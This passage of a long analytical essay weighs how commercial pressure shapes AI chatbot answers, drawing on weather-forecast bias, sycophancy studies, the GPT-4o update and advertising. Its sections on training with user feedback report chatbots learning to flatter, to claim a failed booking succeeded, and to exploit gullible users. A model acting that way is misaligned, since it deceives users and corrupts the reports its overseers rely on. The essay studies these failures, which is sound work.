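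The editing software is a more serious rival explanation. Rose, who helped Bickel and Kim understand that software, is behind both the technical explanation and the commercial one. Both may be true if a company that hears few complaints about forecasting too much rain is slow to fix a tool that causes the error. The evidence for deliberate shading is stronger for the 50% policy than for the famous 20% forecasts.

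### Newer rankings, and the public data underneath them

Commercial forecasters now do very well in rankings. ForecastWatch's *Analysis of 2024 One to Five Day Out Forecasts* (2025) compared 15 providers on temperature and rain and ranked Microsoft first worldwide, with an accuracy of 79.51%. Foreca, a Finnish company that came first for rain probabilities in Europe, says the sample was about 3.5 million forecasts. A combined accuracy figure can't show whether forecasters still overstate small chances of rain, because it mostly measures other things.

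A different ForecastWatch report, covering 2021 to 2024, gave first place to The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel's website and app. The company commissioned the report, according to its *TWCo Timeline Leading with Accuracy* (2025). This resembles a borrower paying for its own credit rating, though a rival that doubted the result could save the forecasts and score them itself.

Public providers did less well in a British test. Which?'s *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* reports a University of Reading test that ranked The Weather Channel first and AccuWeather second. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, came third and the BBC fifth.

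In a larger test at Reading, the BBC and Met Office apps gave rain a more than 50% chance 17% of the time, while it actually rained 12% of the time. Which? treats this as overestimation, and it may be, but well-calibrated apps could produce the same figures. For example, if they gave rain a 60% chance 17% of the time and a 2% chance otherwise, it would rain about 12% of the time. A calibration table would settle whether the apps overestimated rain.

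None of these comparisons is between purely public and purely private forecasts. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) quotes the writer Michael Lewis, who described private forecasters as totally dependent on the National Weather Service. A Weather Service spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the agency doesn't compete with commercial services and supplies "foundational data" for them to build on.

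Lewis's description may be too strong for the largest companies today. The Weather Company runs its own global model and is developing a faster one with Nvidia. Forecasters can also use the global model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, though governments pay for that too. The atmospheric scientist Cliff Mass rated the European model above the Weather Service's in an interview carried by WUKY (2025).

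A commercial forecast that beats the Weather Service's therefore owes some of its accuracy to public money, and political interference with public weather data could damage both forecasts. According to Silver's book, the wet bias grows as forecasts move away from the government's data and closer to the consumer. Companies also decide at the consumer end how to present their answers to the people they need to please.

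### Which AI answers resemble a rain forecast

Some chatbot answers can be checked even sooner than a weather forecast. A programmer can run code within seconds, and a reader can look up a quotation. Predictions about tomorrow's football match or next week's delivery take a little longer to check, but the result is clear and anyone can score them.

A pension plan may take thirty years to fail, and by then nobody is likely to remember which assistant recommended it. Someone who settles a lawsuit on a chatbot's advice will never learn what a trial would have brought. No later event will show whether a chatbot's praise for a poem was accurate. To check answers like these, someone has to judge whether the evidence supported them when the chatbot gave them, which takes expertise and is usually more work than checking whether it rained.

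Good results on questions that are settled quickly are weak evidence of good results on questions that take longer to settle. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were well calibrated for probabilities between 40% and 90%, but its forecasts for eight days ahead were worse than the average. Similarly, a chatbot could write reliable code and still be far too encouraging about a business plan.

Even when a question is settled quickly, someone has to record the forecasts and compare them with the outcomes. Bickel and Kim could do this because The Weather Channel gave everyone in a zip code the same number on a public website. An auditor can score a chatbot's answers in the same way, but a neutral question won't reveal how the chatbot treats users who have said what answer they hope for. To test that, the auditor would have to include those hopes in the question and check whether the chatbot's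 probability changes.

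## How commercial pressure enters an AI system

An AI company can end up with a flattering chatbot without anyone asking for one, much as The Weather Channel may have drifted into its wet bias. Commercial pressure can affect the chatbot's answers through several stages of training and testing. At most of these stages, the company uses people's approval as a stand-in for truth because approval is cheaper to collect.

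To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, called preference training, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. They then have the chatbot write many answers and adjust it so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Finally, the company tests the new version on a small share of its users and looks at how they rate it and how much they use it.

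### What the raters prefer

Suppose a user writes, "I take vitamin C every day and haven't had a cold in years, so it obviously works." One answer explains that trials found no such effect for most people, and another praises the habit as sensible. A rater who doesn't know about the trials may pick the warmer answer, and the reward model will then score similar answers higher.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured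 truthful answers.

Researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, each the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters weren't the people who held the false beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up, so some of them probably chose the sycophantic answer because they believed it, not because it flattered them.

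In October 2026, researchers at Meta revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They report that raters in Anthropic's data chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 points there, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. Agreeing was often appropriate because the user was right.

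When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The two groups saw different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company that relies on votes from its own users, the cheapest source of ratings, could be collecting more bias towards agreeable answers than one that pays for a carefully chosen panel.

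Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. The Meta researchers trained a small model using judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble; randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

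### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when developers train a chatbot on a biased reward model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.) Take a question that contains a false belief. The chatbot can agree with the belief or correct it, and their result implies that

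odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (A / C),

where A is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers the chatbot might give, and C is the same average over its corrections. Here r is an answer's score, and β is how hard the training pushes the chatbot towards high scores.

Suppose raters pick agreement over correction 60% of the time, and that all agreeing answers score the same, as do all corrections. The usual kind of reward model turns that preference into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so A/C is 1.5 multiplied by itself β times. If the chatbot agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training, it will agree this often afterwards:

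| Training pressure (β) | Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Raters prefer correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 46% | 7% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the chatbot, in either direction.

Hard training can increase sycophancy that gentle training would reduce. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's agreeing answers score one point below its corrections, but the other 5% are charming enough to score four points above them. Corrections score better on average, and gentle training (β = 0.1) lowers the chatbot's agreement rate from 20% to 19%. Hard training (β = 1) raises it to 43% instead, because it makes the charming answers much more common.

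Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and compared the average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also examined one fully trained chatbot, which was more sycophantic than the version before preference training.

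The evidence on Claude 2 was more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy grew during its preference training, but some sycophancy was already present when that training began, so earlier stages must also have contributed.

The formula has no term for money, so a university that trained just as hard on the same comparisons would get the same bias. Income matters through the developer's choices, such as whom to ask for comparisons, how hard to train, and whether to subtract points for agreeing with false claims. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, and they haven't tested whether it preserves the other benefits of preference training. A company whose users like being agreed with has less reason to fund this detection and testing.

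### Training on customers' own ratings

A chatbot company can also train its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These cost almost nothing to collect, and pleasing the users who give them is good for business. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person rating the answer is the one who asked the question, as it is with these ratings, because someone with a false belief will tend to approve of an answer that agrees with it.

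*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In one test, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that didn't work. Users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so over several rounds of training it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of travelling, which is harder to spot.

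In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. After training, the chatbot encouraged these habits in those users and gave the others proper advice. Standard tests of sycophancy barely detected the change, so a good average score is weak evidence that a chatbot treats everybody well.

No real people took part, and the chatbots were small by today's standards. The background information often hinted at which users were gullible, though Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on those hints. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit users who reward bad answers, but don't measure how many such users a real company has.

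### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind with GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released on 24 and 25 April, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that the updated model had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and praised a deliberately absurd business idea.

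The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thinks ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. That is plausible, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that putting a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

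The update did well on most of the checks before release. Results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, in which a small group gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Such a test measures ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a version that pleases people would do well whether or not its answers are true.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company put its users' approval ahead of its testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call." By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

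Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and invite some users to try models earlier. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when a bad answer eventually hurts the user, as when a flattered restaurant owner runs out of money, but it would do little for the vitamin C enthusiast, who may never become dissatisfied.

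This account comes from OpenAI, which didn't publish how much weight it gave each signal. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had released no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to verify them. OpenAI's statements show that customer approval entered the process twice, first as a training signal and then as the deciding argument for release. They don't show that anyone at the company wanted a flattering model in order to make money.

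### Adverts beside the answer

ChatGPT carried no adverts when OpenAI released that update. It now shows them to adults on the free service and on the Go subscription, which costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI says that more expensive subscriptions and business accounts have none, and that free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

ChatGPT's adverts began as labelled boxes below the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model uses several turns of conversation to work out what the user wants, and advertisers compete in an auction for the space. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system may also draw on the user's wider activity in ChatGPT. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a test of picture adverts that appear while ChatGPT is generating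 an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes safeguards meant to keep adverts out of sensitive conversations.

OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts don't influence answers, that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. PPC Land, a trade publication, links the first promise to reports in December 2025 that OpenAI's models could prioritise sponsored content.

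Rivals have made different choices. Anthropic promised to keep adverts out of conversations with Claude and publicised that promise in a Super Bowl advert. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for adverts in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, dropped its adverts in February, according to *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?* on an anonymous website.

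OpenAI's promise clearly rules out selling advertisers a sentence inside an answer. A less obvious danger is that the company could favour versions of the model whose answers happen to sell more adverts. Suppose someone asks about a dripping tap. One version suggests a new washer that costs pennies, and another suggests a new tap, which makes the advert below the answer much more valuable. If staff compared the two versions by revenue, they would choose the second, even though no advertiser had influenced the answer. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, which should prevent this as long as advertising revenue plays no part in choosing between versions.

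Outsiders would struggle to check whether advertising had slanted an AI system's answers. An auditor could ask the same questions from accounts with and without adverts, and a consistent difference would be suspicious. But if both kinds of account used the same slanted model, the auditor would find no difference.

### What happens when a model is told to sell

Researchers can test what a chatbot does if its owner tells it to favour sponsors. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, while others talked to one of five leading AI models.

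| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

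Placement alone had little effect, so a separate advert below a neutral answer probably influences people much less than a recommendation within the answer. That supports OpenAI's decision to keep adverts separate from answers. Labels barely helped when the chatbot's answer promoted products, and the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to distinguish from chance. Labelling adverts therefore won't be enough if companies ever let them into the answer.

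The five models didn't differ reliably in how well they persuaded people. All of them followed the instruction, so in this experiment, whether users got biased advice depended on what the owner asked for. However, choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people might resist persuasion more when buying a car.

Users can sometimes undo the effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed every model's preference for sponsored products. According to the paper, teaching users to make such requests doesn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. The remedy also depends on users suspecting a bias. In Salvi and colleagues' study, fewer than a quarter of the people whom chatbots openly tried to persuade noticed any bias.

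*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that telling a chatbot to serve adverts while answering also lowered its performance by roughly 2% on some benchmarks.

### Customers who lose money on wrong answers

Business customers often create the opposite pressure. If an insurer uses a model to process 10,000 claims a month and each mistake costs it $40, a model that gets 3% of claims wrong costs it $4,000 a month more than one that gets 2% wrong. A more pleasing tone doesn't offset that loss. The insurer can also have staff recheck a random sample of claims, which avoids the problem of checking only the surprising answers.

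This pressure can affect training itself. When customers pay for working software, developers can score a model's code by running tests on it instead of asking people whether they like it. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward which directly tracks correctness shouldn't favour wrong answers unless it is badly specified. Business income gives companies a reason to do more training of this kind.

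When business buyers demand accuracy, ordinary users benefit to the extent that they get the same model. But a company can make a model better at code and still tune its conversation to please users. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that focused on personality and helpfulness. Business buyers don't always want accuracy, either. A manager may choose an assistant because the staff enjoy using it, and a shop may want its chatbot to be accurate about delivery dates but flattering about its products.

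Liability can discourage misleading answers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has reason to demand accuracy from the company that supplies the model. Liability is a weaker deterrent where harm is hard to trace, as when a customer spends years buying vitamins they don't need.

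AI companies also face pressure from public officials. Georgetown Law (2025) describes a letter from 44 state attorneys general to leading AI executives about chatbots' harm to children and teenagers. It proposes that companies separate decisions about model safety from the pursuit of revenue and stop rewarding executives for sycophantic designs that keep users coming back. It doubts that companies will take these steps unprompted, since doing so may conflict with how they make money.

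### The case that trust pays

Companies reply that misleading users would be bad business. OpenAI argues that people bring important and personal tasks to ChatGPT because they trust it, and that its long-term aim is to build products that people and businesses find valuable enough to pay for. Current prices support this argument. In early December, adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, or a little under $3 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying. A Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year, about as much as OpenAI earns from advertising to 35 free users.

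That balance may change as advertising income grows. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to the business. OpenAI has also said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to keep adverts separate from answers.

The GPT-4o episode supports the companies' case, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after its flattery had become embarrassing. But a company's reputation suffers only from faults that people notice. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its measures of trust and overall experience had remained strong as it expanded advertising. Those measures can't establish whether the answers are truthful. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people who used the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used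 the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them towards a sponsor's book.

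## Do users reward flattery?

A chatbot company gains from flattery only if flattered users rate the product higher, come back more often or pay for longer. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well in its A/B test, but the update changed several things at once, so experiments that vary how far a chatbot sides with its users are more informative. On the whole, they suggest that people rate a chatbot lower when it tells them they are wrong, but don't want one that flatters them more than ordinary chatbots do.

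### An approving chatbot against a disapproving one

The best-known evidence that users reward flattery is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. (If that is a ratio, the models' rate was about 58%. If it is a gap in percentage points, it was 87%.)

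The models also endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, all chosen because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the endorsement rate was 47%. The rates for advice and harmful acts exclude most answers, which neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. A typical model took a clear side on about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests.

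Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being at fault in a dilemma taken from Reddit and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight rounds.

People who received approval rated the response 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted its source 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. These percentages compare average ratings on seven-point scales, so the last figure doesn't mean that 13% more people would return. In the live chats, the wish to return rose by about 0.6 points.

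Approval also changed how people saw the conflict. After the live chats, those who had received approval felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

A friendlier tone doesn't seem to explain the preference. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one, but tone had no reliable effect on quality ratings or the wish to return. Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They may have liked it partly because they took its agreement as a sign of good judgement, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory predicts.

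The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Someone who describes a painful argument and is told it was their own fault may well rate the chatbot lower. The approving chatbot in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, so the experiment compared roughly normal behaviour with much harsher behaviour. The result gives companies a reason not to make their chatbots disapproving, but it can't show whether companies would gain by making their chatbots more flattering.

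### An ordinary chatbot against a more flattering one

The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested that in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some savings and how much tax a household owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking to a chatbot, either an ordinary one designed to resemble ChatGPT or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

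The ordinary chatbot was clearly slanted. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

Without a chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. The most likely reason is that a slanted conversation still contained useful information, including some arguments against the user's leaning. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

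The more flattering chatbot raised the share of favourable considerations to 77%. The gap between the groups was then about the same as without any chatbot, so the extra flattery cancelled the benefit of the conversation but didn't push people to extremes.

Participants didn't reward the extra flattery either. On five-point scales, they rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference could easily be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann gave a random 1% of participants the chatbot they chose, so they had some reason to answer sincerely.

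All these differences are very small. Replacing the older GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 had a much larger effect, raising usefulness by 0.18 points and the share of users who wanted the same chatbot again by 5.6 percentage points. A company competing for these users would have gained far more from a better model than from any change in how much the chatbot flattered them.

But a decision about tax is less personal than a quarrel with a sister, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake. Their participants were less keen to consult a chatbot on moral questions than on questions that were complicated or had a correct answer. If users outside the experiment behave the same way, much of the demand for AI advice comes from people who want help getting something right.

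### How both results can be right

The two experiments used different tasks and measured different outcomes, but they differed most in the chatbots they compared. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that agreed an ordinary amount with one that agreed more. Both results follow if users like agreement up to a point and dislike it beyond that.

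Suppose we place chatbots on a scale of agreeableness from 0 to 10, and users' satisfaction is

100 − (a − 6.5)²,

where a is the chatbot's position on the scale. A disapproving chatbot at 2 scores about 80, an ordinary one at 6 scores almost 100, and a very flattering one at 8 scores about 98. An experiment comparing the chatbots at 2 and 6 would find that users strongly prefer agreement. One comparing those at 6 and 8 would find that they slightly dislike more of it.

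These invented numbers illustrate a profit-seeking company's incentives. The company would have no reason to move from 6 to 8. But if the evidence supported agreeing with users only as often as a chatbot at 4 does, becoming truthful would lower satisfaction to about 94. Competition would then keep flattery from growing without removing existing flattery.

Naveed and Fain (*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026) came closer to tracing the whole curve by testing four versions of one OpenAI model. They asked 200 people to each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one version and then rate it. Separately, they measured how often each version still gave correct answers after a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong ones. The table shows how each version's ratings differed from those of the accuracy-first version, in points on a five-point scale.

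| Version of the model | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Told to be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users liked the accuracy-first version least, but they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. A company that looked only at these ratings would leave the model as it was. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences between the other three. Participants never saw the accuracy test, so they weren't knowingly choosing a pleasant but unreliable chatbot over a reliable one.

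In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read replies to descriptions of conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the replies became sycophantic.

The fall was clearest in conflicts at work and somewhat milder in some personal ones. In relationship conflicts, the most gushing replies even seemed warmer than merely sycophantic ones. The most profitable level of agreement may therefore be higher for an app people use to talk about their partners than for one that helps them plan a project.

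People choose a sycophantic chatbot when the alternatives offer little agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. The researchers had used a second AI step to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot, so it was probably less agreeable than the products people normally use. The result therefore doesn't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's.

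A separate study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the harms researchers find depend partly on the comparison they choose. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral one did, and were no worse at considering that person's point of view. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic, rather than approval making them less so.

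### What companies have supplied

If more flattery brought in more customers, models should have become more flattering as competition grew. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend by sending the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chat products of September 2026.

Every model raised more considerations for what the user was leaning toward than against it. The first few models were somewhat less slanted than later ones, but there has been no detectable trend since 2024. The share of supporting considerations fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ratings of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either.

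We would expect this if companies had found the level of flattery users like and stayed there. But they could also have reached similar levels without measuring demand, by using similar training methods on similar human ratings.

The test was also limited to each model's first reply to questions about economic decisions. In about a quarter of cases, the raters found no considerations on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted those replies as perfectly balanced. The test left out the memory of past conversations that consumer products can use, so a company could look unchanged even if its product became more flattering as it stored more information about its users.

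Sycophancy differs between companies' models. Yu and Rau gave 20 real conflicts to ten models and had the models rate all the replies for sycophancy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8, scored highest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was in between.

All these companies need customers, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't force them to the same level of sycophancy. A ranking like this may not last, though, since an earlier Gemini model was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT's personal-advice questions.

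### Agreement or a considerate manner?

A truthful company would lose less if users mainly want a chatbot to listen to them, because a chatbot can listen and still tell them they are wrong. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

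Common measures of sycophancy may confuse it with receptiveness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used an AI model to rewrite human replies to people's accounts of conflicts, making the replies engage more openly with those people's views. The replies' verdicts stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten versions scored as much more sycophantic. A company that trained its chatbot to minimise such a score could make it colder without making it more truthful.

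*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people's trust in a chatbot was unrelated to how uncritically it seemed to agree with them. They were less inclined to trust or use it when it seemed obsequious, and more inclined to when it seemed excited. These are correlations, so people may see excitement in chatbots they already like. Still, the results suggest that users respond differently to different parts of flattery.

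The evidence from Cheng and colleagues is less encouraging, because warm wording didn't make disapproval more popular. But a chatbot can sound warm without showing that it has understood someone. A better test would compare four replies to the same person, covering every combination of agreeing or not and carefully acknowledging their view or not. Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effects of agreement and acknowledgement either, because their instructions changed both the chatbot's manner and its willingness to agree.

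### After several weeks

Users might tire of repeated flattery, or they might form a habit of seeking it. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood from the start, and that feeling grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. Their preference for close friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale.

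They also became slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. The measure was exploratory and the effect is small, so the finding needs to be replicated.

If the shift in where people turn for advice is real and lasts, a company could profit from flattery because users might come to choose its chatbot first for a certain kind of problem. Ratings of single conversations wouldn't capture this effect. The sycophantic group didn't stay in the study at a noticeably higher rate than the other chatbot groups, but we can infer little about real customers from that because participants earned a bonus for finishing.

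### When users notice

Flattery can also drive away users who recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad. Others asked the same question with a different slant, or compared its answers with a rival's.

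Some users who noticed the flattery wrote standing instructions asking for criticism, and others learned to skip the compliments. A few moved to another company's chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One user, who had believed in a project because of ChatGPT's praise, lost all motivation to continue after deciding the praise was meaningless.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the Reddit discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9.5% was negative. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation said the affirmation had helped them. The estimates are rough because they come from counting emotional words in posts found by keyword. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit also aren't typical users.

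A chatbot that praises a bad idea may lose users who proposed the idea as a test, but users who sincerely believe in it have much less reason to switch to a rival and are more likely to be harmed by the praise.

### What only the companies can measure

None of these experiments shows whether flattery keeps customers. In most, participants were paid to hold short conversations and then said what they thought. A subscriber decides each month whether to pay again, usually after many conversations, and can leave for a rival at any time.

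Small differences in cancellation rates matter to a company. Suppose 5% of subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 20 months. If a less agreeable chatbot raised the rate to 5.5%, the average stay would fall to about 18 months, and the company would lose roughly 9% of its income from each subscriber. A study would need about 31,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably in one month, far more than any of these studies had.

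The most useful evidence would come from a company randomly giving some subscribers a version that is equally capable and polite but agrees with them less when the evidence is against them. The company would record who cancelled over the next year. It should report results separately for personal advice and for work, since users seem to tolerate more flattery in personal matters. It should also follow people who acted on the chatbot's advice, because a subscriber who learns that its praise was undeserved may leave long after a short trial would have ended. Companies with millions of subscribers could run this experiment, and they already record who cancels and when.

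## Political pressure on publicly funded sources

A publicly funded broadcaster may lose a great deal if it displeases a minister, because governments can use funding, appointments and law to shape what a source reports. Such influence is known as political capture.

The BBC is exposed to most of these pressures. Ministers set the licence fee, and the government chooses the chair and four of the other 13 members of the board. The BBC's Royal Charter, which sets out its duties and how it is run, expires at the end of 2027. The UK government's *Review of the BBC Royal Charter 2025 to 2027* (2025) describes the Charter as a guarantee of independence from the government and makes a government department responsible for drafting the next one.

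The BBC's Charter requires it to provide impartial news. Editors can cite that duty when a minister asks for more favourable coverage, but ministers can also cite it when they complain about a report. Some governments can apply pressure more directly by dismissing officials. A US president can remove the head of a statistics agency at short notice, although British ministers can't dismiss the BBC's director-general.

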